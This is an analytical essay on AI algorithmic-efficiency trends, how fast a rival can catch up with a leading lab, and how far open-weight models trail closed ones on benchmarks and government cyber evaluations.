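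The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a check at small scale. Contestants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The training data stay the same, and every record comes with its code. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* compared these records with the original GPT-2 from 2019 and found an efficiency gain of about 1.6× a year. Rough allowances for better data and more efficient use of data raise the figure to about 2.2×. Competitors may have found tricks that work only for this contest, so even 1.6× could be somewhat high for general training.

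Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion from the first version of the *Origin* experiments. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months when compute grows as it did historically, but about every 13 months (1.9× a year) when compute is held at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute comes from the one-time move to transformers.

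### Innovations that need large runs

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide algorithmic innovations into two kinds. Compute-independent innovations help about equally in small and large training runs, while compute-dependent ones help mainly in large runs and may do harm in small ones. They tested the distinction on two versions of a GPT-2-style model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. For each innovation, they measured how many training steps the model needed to match the unmodified version.

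Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention, three changes whose benefits supposedly don't depend on the amount of compute, together made training 3.5 times as efficient in the smaller model but only 1.8 times as efficient in the larger one. Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, rotary embeddings encode word order, and FlashAttention mostly makes the same computation run faster on the hardware. Two changes meant to reduce the computing resources used by attention, the step in which a transformer compares words, lowered efficiency, but by less in the larger model. Multi-query attention cut efficiency to 0.67 of the baseline in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger one, while sparse attention cut it to 0.52 and 0.96.

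These results are suggestive, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The compute-dependent changes became less harmful in the larger model but did not help at either size. Sanderson and colleagues rely on earlier papers to estimate the gains from these changes at large scale, which they put at 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture of experts. The changes classed as compute-independent lost much of their value in the larger model, so the distinction between the two kinds is not clear-cut.

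The *Origin* study treated mixture of experts as a fixed 2× gain. Forethought cites later experiments that found gains of 7× at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in one case and 20× at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in another, and the gain was still growing with compute. If those results hold, even more of past progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

### Why a poor rival may catch up more slowly

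The access-time formula uses the same rate of algorithmic progress for every developer. If the largest gains appear only in large runs, an average taken from ever larger models overstates how much a developer on a small, fixed budget gains from new methods. At 1.6× a year from algorithms and 1.4× from hardware, that developer's costs would take about 34 months to fall tenfold. With the standard 3× from algorithms instead of 1.6×, they would take about 19 months.

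Measured progress also depends on the baseline. If developers discovered nothing new and simply trained larger transformers each year, the transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs of equal performance would still grow by about 63% a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. Someone using LSTMs as the baseline would record rapid algorithmic progress, even though the compute needed to train any given transformer had not fallen. A rival without enough compute to train one would be no closer to doing so.

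Rivals already use transformers, so they can't gain from that change a second time, which gives a hedger some reason to expect slower erosion than the historical average suggests. But a new breakthrough of the same kind could be worse for the hedger than steady progress. By the *Origin* figures, a result that needed 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP with an LSTM would need only about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> with a transformer. A new method with similar properties would cut the compute needed for today's strongest capabilities more abruptly than for weaker ones. The leader could use it to move further ahead, but anyone who learned the method could reach the capability the leader was holding in reserve. This is an inference from the experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues stress how much more large developers gain.

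Developers with little compute may also direct their research differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until compute becomes the limit, after which capability stalls. It adds that researchers with fixed compute might instead develop methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

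### Starting from somebody else's model

A poor rival doesn't need to repeat the large training run if another developer has paid for it and published the weights. The rival can get the benefits of scale-dependent methods by downloading those weights.

I think this reply is right for capabilities that a released model already has, so the small-scale rates of 1.6× to 2.2× are weak evidence of how soon a rival can obtain those capabilities.

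 The date depends instead on when somebody publishes a strong enough model.

Distillation works in a similar way. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute another developer had already used to train BERT. Savings of this size could explain why Scher's catch-up rates are so much higher than the experimental ones, although Ho and colleagues still found a rate of about 6× a year after excluding the models they knew to be distilled.

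The reply is weaker for capabilities beyond the best released model. To reach those, the rival has to do some of its own training, which may need scale too. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works much better in large models, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before a developer can reward its successes, but it has no clean measurement of this effect. If Forethought is right, a rival that starts from a strong released model overcomes part of this obstacle but still needs substantial compute to train that model into a better agent.

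### What the estimates leave out

Developers of closed models often do not disclose their training compute, so outsiders must estimate it or leave the model out. Either choice can distort the result. A few wrong compute figures led early versions of Scher's analysis to produce rates as high as 200×. Scher also acknowledges that OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute, but left it out for lack of a good estimate. Including it would have made the fall in compute at that level less steep.

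The compute figures also mostly cover pretraining, a limitation that matters more as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about as much on some tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. No public data set is good enough to turn such one-off gains into a yearly rate.

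Data may be the largest factor the experiments leave out. Ho suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better training data, including text written by other models. Gundlach is more doubtful and estimates that data quality alone gave a gain of perhaps 2× to 4× between GPT-2 and its later replications. The answer affects how fast a head start erodes, because a rival can download a public data set in a day but may never get access to a private one.

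Finally, most benchmarks consist of short questions, and a hedger cares about long autonomous work. Ho and colleagues tried to connect the two through a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people take over them. Their capability score predicted the time horizon fairly well (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.85):

time horizon = e<sup>3.69*C* − 4.58</sup>

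Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at a fixed level of training compute. By this formula, that gain roughly triples the length of the tasks a model can complete each year. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units implies that task length grows by a factor of 1.4 to 6.3 a year. But the time horizons come from software tasks, and they caution that benchmarks often lack realism. A model that can finish a long programming task may still fail at equally long work that can't be checked automatically.

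The table shows how many months better methods alone would take to cut the cost of a fixed capability tenfold, calculated from each yearly rate as 12 × ln(10)/ln(rate). Cheaper hardware would shorten these times.

| Study | Method | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Formula fitted to 231 language models, pretraining only | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 28 months (15 to 47) |
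| Ho and colleagues | Common capability scale combined with training compute | 6× (1× to 50×) | 15 months (from 7 months to never) |
| Scher | Least compute used to reach each score, distillation included | 16× to 57× | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Ho's overall judgment, post-training included | 10× (2× to 50×) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to large runs, compared with LSTMs | 2.1× | 37 months, but longer for a rival that already uses transformers |
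| Gundlach | Speedrun records at a fixed small scale | 1.6×, or 2.2× with better data | 59 months, or 35 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Individual innovations tested at two small sizes | No yearly rate; three innovations together gave 1.8× to 3.5× | Not reached by these three innovations |

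## What the laboratories' own records show

When a laboratory finds a better way to train models, its head start grows until rivals learn the method. After that, the improvement speeds up everyone's progress. Most of the outside estimates above pool many developers, so they can't separate gains that one laboratory keeps to itself from gains that spread. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their internal measurements, and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's private data.

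### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large amount of data. The convergence model uses pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a language model gives to each token that actually comes next. A language model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

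OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

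In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss across the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

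An acceleration is surprising because diminishing returns would flatten the curve of a developer that scaled up at a steady pace with unchanged methods.

The measurement could be faulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small and that its models split text into tokens differently, which may distort comparisons. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

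### A backlog of research

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the steep fall, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary human research at once, then trained larger models in quick succession on chips it already had. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the data, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart.

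If gw's backlog explanation is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its stored research. The steep decline could continue if AI is now speeding up the research itself. A few months of data after the break are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A hedger should worry about backlogs in either case. Judging by its models, OpenAI's pretraining appeared to have stalled in 2025, but the laboratory was accumulating methods that it could use in its next large run. A rival's latency can therefore fall for two years without visible change in its models. A pause could have the same effect. Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits to loss that they would not cross until they can monitor their models well enough. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding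 better ways to train.

### Ability that loss doesn't measure

Pretraining loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model useful. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score much as Ho and colleagues did, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

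Conversely, Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own version has a break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a December research note, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that the performance of OpenAI's models has depended to varying degrees on this skill and on a better base model.

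Post-training gains are easier for a follower to add to a model that somebody else has pretrained. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that when base-model loss stayed the same, open-weight reasoning models' scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Published weights can therefore keep getting more dangerous for years after release, as people learn to train them further. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the best closed models.

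### A lead made of methods

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI with his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of recent capability gains. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. GPT-4 took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2023, so these models used less than ten times as much.

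If outsiders overestimated the compute, they underestimated how efficient Anthropic's methods were. A hedger that counts chips may therefore underestimate its rivals, because a rival with the right methods may need far fewer chips than public figures suggest. A lead based on methods is also easier to lose than one based on data centers, because a departing employee can take an idea to another company, while a rival that wants more chips has to buy or build them.

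Compute still limits who can find the methods. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. A follower with few chips may be able to use a method it could not have discovered on its own.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to METR's analysis as Techkoll reports it, but the change is less pronounced than OpenAI's. One reason may be that OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies tested their models on different data, so the gap between the two curves doesn't measure how far apart the companies are.

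Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, public knowledge alone improved efficiency about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9× a year. A rival could have made all of these gains without espionage. The large share due to data suggests that a laboratory that wants to protect its lead should guard its training data at least as closely as its model designs.

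### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal records of benchmark scores, training compute and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

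METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI doing research work. Taken literally, this estimate means Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But dprkay also finds that the data fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier rate. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as an important factor.

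Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have other reasons for secrecy, but this one implies that Anthropic believes its rivals don't already have the methods. OpenAI had a similar concern about its loss figures. Pachocki writes that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

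Published statements can also obscure how fast a laboratory's research is moving. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A hedger that relied on the public version would have been only slightly wrong about the speed but would have missed how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

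### A new acceleration or a late one

When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times, so Anthropic may have been catching up on something that others already had. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), notes that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic roughly doubled in speed once each, at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic only in late 2025. On this reading, METR measured the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later.

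Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the earlier acceleration of the whole frontier to April 2024 and also links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If nostalgebraist is right, the two dates suggest that a major method took roughly 12 to 18 months to produce its full gains at a second leading laboratory. This estimate is inferred from two noisy trends. Anthropic is also an unusually strong follower, so a weaker one might take longer.

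Google DeepMind's experience makes it harder to treat Anthropic as typical. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed one Gemini 4 model's unusually high score to more compute and organizational investment. However, The News International reported in November that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

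METR, which had evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The most likely explanation is a mixture of AI and other factors. The proportions matter to a hedger because a gain from reinforcement learning stops being an advantage once other laboratories have it, whereas AI that speeds up research could keep widening the leader's margin.

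### Who gets the faster research

A leading laboratory can use its best models before anyone else. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The laboratories also run their models on far more compute than outsiders can afford.

Followers can buy or download models that are nearly as good, though heavy use is expensive. According to dprkay, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 of AI a day in mid-August 2026. At that rate, twenty researchers would use $37.5 million over 250 days, almost four times the budget of the $10 million rival in the earlier examples. dprkay guesses that if $7,500 is the public price, OpenAI's own cost is about a tenth of that. A follower buying from OpenAI would not get that discount.

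Gan's model of a leader and a follower can show how much the distribution of these tools matters. If the leader stops developing when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

months, where *a* is the follower's own monthly progress and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by picking up the leader's work. The table uses invented values. The leader starts at 1 unit of progress a month and the follower at 0.5, *δ* is 0.1, and the gap has settled at its long-run size before the leader stops.

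| Whose research doubles in speed | Gap when the leader stops | Months until the follower catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 5 | 6.9 |
| Both, before the leader stops | 10 | 6.9 |
| Only the leader's, before it stops | 15 | 13.9 |
| Only the follower's, after the leader stops | 5 | 4.1 |

Equal help doubles the gap in capability but leaves the catch-up time unchanged, while private tools double the catch-up time. The last row shows the bad case for a hedger, in which it stops developing while a third developer keeps selling better research tools and the follower uses them. A hedger that keeps developing avoids this only if it is willing to use tools of similar strength in its own research. AI might also help followers reproduce other people's results, which would raise *δ* and shorten all of these times.

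Scarce compute could limit how much AI labor helps both the leader and its followers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips holds research back. It doesn't rule out a later bottleneck. If one appears, extra AI labor would help a follower with few chips less than it would help a leader with enough compute to run experiments.

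### Numbers the laboratories could publish

A laboratory could reveal much more about how its methods would help a follower without describing the methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies usually take their newest model and calculate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match it. In his invented example, a new model uses 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup>, a gain of about 3×. But some new methods work better in larger runs. If the company tested the new methods with last year's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to match the result, a gain of 2.5×. The second calculation comes closer to what a follower with last year's compute would gain by learning the new methods. Davidson wants companies to publish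 it for a different reason, to help predict whether AI research could accelerate itself.

Measuring the spread of methods directly would require knowing when a laboratory found a method and when a rival first used it. Laboratories have little reason to disclose either date.

Even a complete set of such dates would not show how far apart two laboratories are in autonomous work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths predicted from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A rival that matched either company's benchmark scores could still be well behind or slightly ahead of it in getting an autonomous system to do useful work.

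## How far released models trail closed ones

A rival that never learns a leading laboratory's methods may still get a model almost as good as the laboratory's by waiting for another developer to publish one. The open-weight lag measures this wait as the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to ten, and estimates for a single model can differ by almost as much.

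### Months and points

A graph of scores over time can show one line for the best closed models and another for the best open-weight ones. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in points on a particular day.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model reached the best open-weight model's score, which is the horizontal distance, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model available that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, a vertical gap of 31 points.

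The lag grew over those 29 days even though Kimi K3.1 Pro did not get worse, because it grows by one day every day until somebody releases a stronger open-weight model, and then it drops. Suppose closed models improve steadily, and every four months a new open-weight model matches the best closed model of two months before. The lag is two months on the day of each release, six months just before the next one, and four months on average. Headlines reporting a lag of "two months" and "four months" could therefore describe the same history. The average is usually more useful to a hedger, because a capability just beyond the latest open-weight model won't be available in one until the next release.

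Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Its earlier analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

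Epoch AI's average lag is four months if the closed model only has to be "not significantly better" than the open-weight one, and six months if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher. Because index scores are estimates, Epoch AI applied the looser test by resampling its benchmark data many times and recalculating every model's score each time. It counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, could pass this test against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from five months earlier, even though Kimi's estimated score is 151.6 and Gemini's is 153.5.

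The vertical gap over the same period averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take almost seven months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points becomes 6 to 9 months. This conversion is rough because the best score rises in jumps, but the result is closer to the strict six-month figure than to the four-month figure in Epoch AI's headline.

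### Public tests and private ones

Another way to measure the lag is to count the time between a closed model first passing some score on a benchmark, such as 50%, and an open-weight model passing the same score. Across about 110 such comparisons on 17 benchmarks, the lag in 2026 was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't download.

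The obvious explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them to the public tests, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government body that tests AI models, compared two sets of results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, the model looked about as capable as closed models from two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

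CAISI scored the models on a common scale much like the one Ho and colleagues built, where every 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
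| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

The two software tests make the best comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public one and 34 behind on the private one. Tuning for public tests can't fully explain this difference, because the model also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. DeepSeek's report did not feature that benchmark, so its developers may have had less reason to prepare for it, but it is also a hard test. On the mathematics test, every model in the table scored above 90%, which leaves little room for a gap. Private tests also tend to be newer and harder, so some of the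 difference between public and private results is probably due to difficulty.

CAISI's eight-month estimate also depends on how it weights its tests. It gives equal weight to five fields, one of which is abstract reasoning, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test in that field that it ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model did poorly on that test, which therefore counted for about a fifth of the result.

The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, instead used the index that Artificial Analysis publishes for new models to measure how far 23 open-weight models trailed closed ones. Each of the 23 had beaten every open-weight model before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest lag. Its estimated lag is therefore either 2.2 months or about eight, depending on whose tests are used.

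Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, gives a reason to distrust any single measure of the gap. The tasks that the industry cares about change every 12 to 18 months, and composite indexes change with them. Leading Chinese developers can keep up as long as they can build or buy training exercises that resemble the tests. Lambert suspects that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American laboratories do, but thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to that. Open-weight models are very far behind on a few unusual tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, and unexpectedly strong on many others. Lambert expects them to struggle more in specialized work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the training data are private, though there is very little evidence there so far.

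Developers' own comparisons deserve the least weight. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, its flagship model of July 2026. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Within days, government testers got a very different result for the same model, though Moonshot's list alone might have suggested that the lag had almost vanished.

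### Long tasks in simulated networks

The tests above are mostly short questions or self-contained problems. Planners concerned about autonomous AI need to know whether open-weight models are as close to closed ones on work that takes many steps. Most of the good evidence comes from cybersecurity, because governments have paid for careful tests there.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks that tested narrow skills. The tasks ranged from problems a technically trained beginner could solve to ones that need a specialist with over ten years' experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about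 as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind.

AISI also tested the models in simulated computer networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack without help. In one of these, "The Last Ones", the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models for this work even when it was new.

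Both open-weight models were further behind on the long task than on the short ones. This fits the earlier reliability calculation, in which a small difference in the error rate at each step becomes a large difference over many steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked a particular security skill or lost track of a long plan. It also treats the result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks, because AISI has only a few simulated networks.

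CAISI's independent *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached similar conclusions. It put the model's cyber capabilities level with Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, and its overall capabilities level with GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. GLM-5.2 again lagged further behind on the private software test than on average. This test, PortBench, involves rewriting a whole program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, although the three models were within a few points of each other in mathematics. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

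Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. In a joint test (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole sequence in one attempt out of ten, while two of the best closed models had finished it in six and seven.

How much that difference matters depends on the consequences of failure. If attempts were independent and failure had no consequences, a model that succeeds one time in ten would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. In the simulation, a failed attempt only used up computing. There were no defenders, and the network was deliberately built with a path to the end. An attacker on a real network would often not get a tenth try, and neither would a state that needed an autonomous system to work the first time in a crisis. The security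 firm Irregular similarly thought that Kimi K3 still lacked the reliability to keep a long operation going after setbacks, more than it lacked basic knowledge. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model could solve some tasks in a test suite on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. The best closed models had first solved tasks in that suite in early 2026.

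Epoch AI has since measured the cyber lag with its own index. Its *Open-weight models* research list includes an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Two months before, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) had reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results can both be right because Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks and CyberGym is only one.

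There is less evidence on autonomous work unrelated to security. Epoch AI found a lag of about 7 months on a test of whether models can reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, which suggests that a lag of roughly half a year is not unique to cyber tests. But the test measures visual reasoning and doesn't require a model to work unsupervised.

### Time horizons

The lag can be measured as a difference in time horizon, which here means the length of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the standard source, but it has little data on recent open-weight models. The last one in its updates through May 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. That model's time horizon was a little under an hour, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out more than eight months earlier.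 GPT-5, which was only three months older than Kimi K2 Thinking, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Before that, METR had tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models and found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as the best models of late 2024. Both results suggest a lag of more than half a year, but they are too old to establish the current lag. METR has limited staff and does not promise to test every important model. Open-weight models take extra work because METR has to find a company that will run them correctly without keeping its private test data. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which limits how well it can measure the strongest closed models.

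A more recent study by Lyptus Research looked at cybersecurity. It covered 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped estimate how long the tasks take people. The Decoder reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, and a summary on the site 4o4-ai identifies the open-weight model as GLM-5, from February 2026. The length of tasks that the best models could complete had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. On that trend, GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

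A lag in months can be converted into a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If the doubling time is *d* months and the lag is *m* months, the closed model can complete tasks 2<sup>*m*/*d*</sup> times as long. With *d* at 4.2, a four-month lag means tasks about twice as long, six months means 2.7 times, and eight months means 3.7 times. If progress sped up, the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in task length, which would help the leader at least in a contest where the stronger system wins. But people would have no more time to prepare between a closed model reaching a given capability and an open one reaching it.

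The Lyptus study also shows that all of these figures depend on how many tokens the models are allowed to use. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress, which is more than the lag itself. A tester could easily double the apparent lag by giving a closed model a much larger budget than an open-weight one, or eliminate it by doing the opposite.

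### What fits on a gaming computer

Downloading a model's weights is free, but running a large model takes expensive hardware. Even at four bits each, a fairly aggressive compression, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill about 1.4 terabytes, the memory of some 44 top gaming graphics cards. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-center chips. Most individuals now can't afford to run the open-weight models that trail closed ones most closely, though a state or a company could rent the hardware fairly easily.

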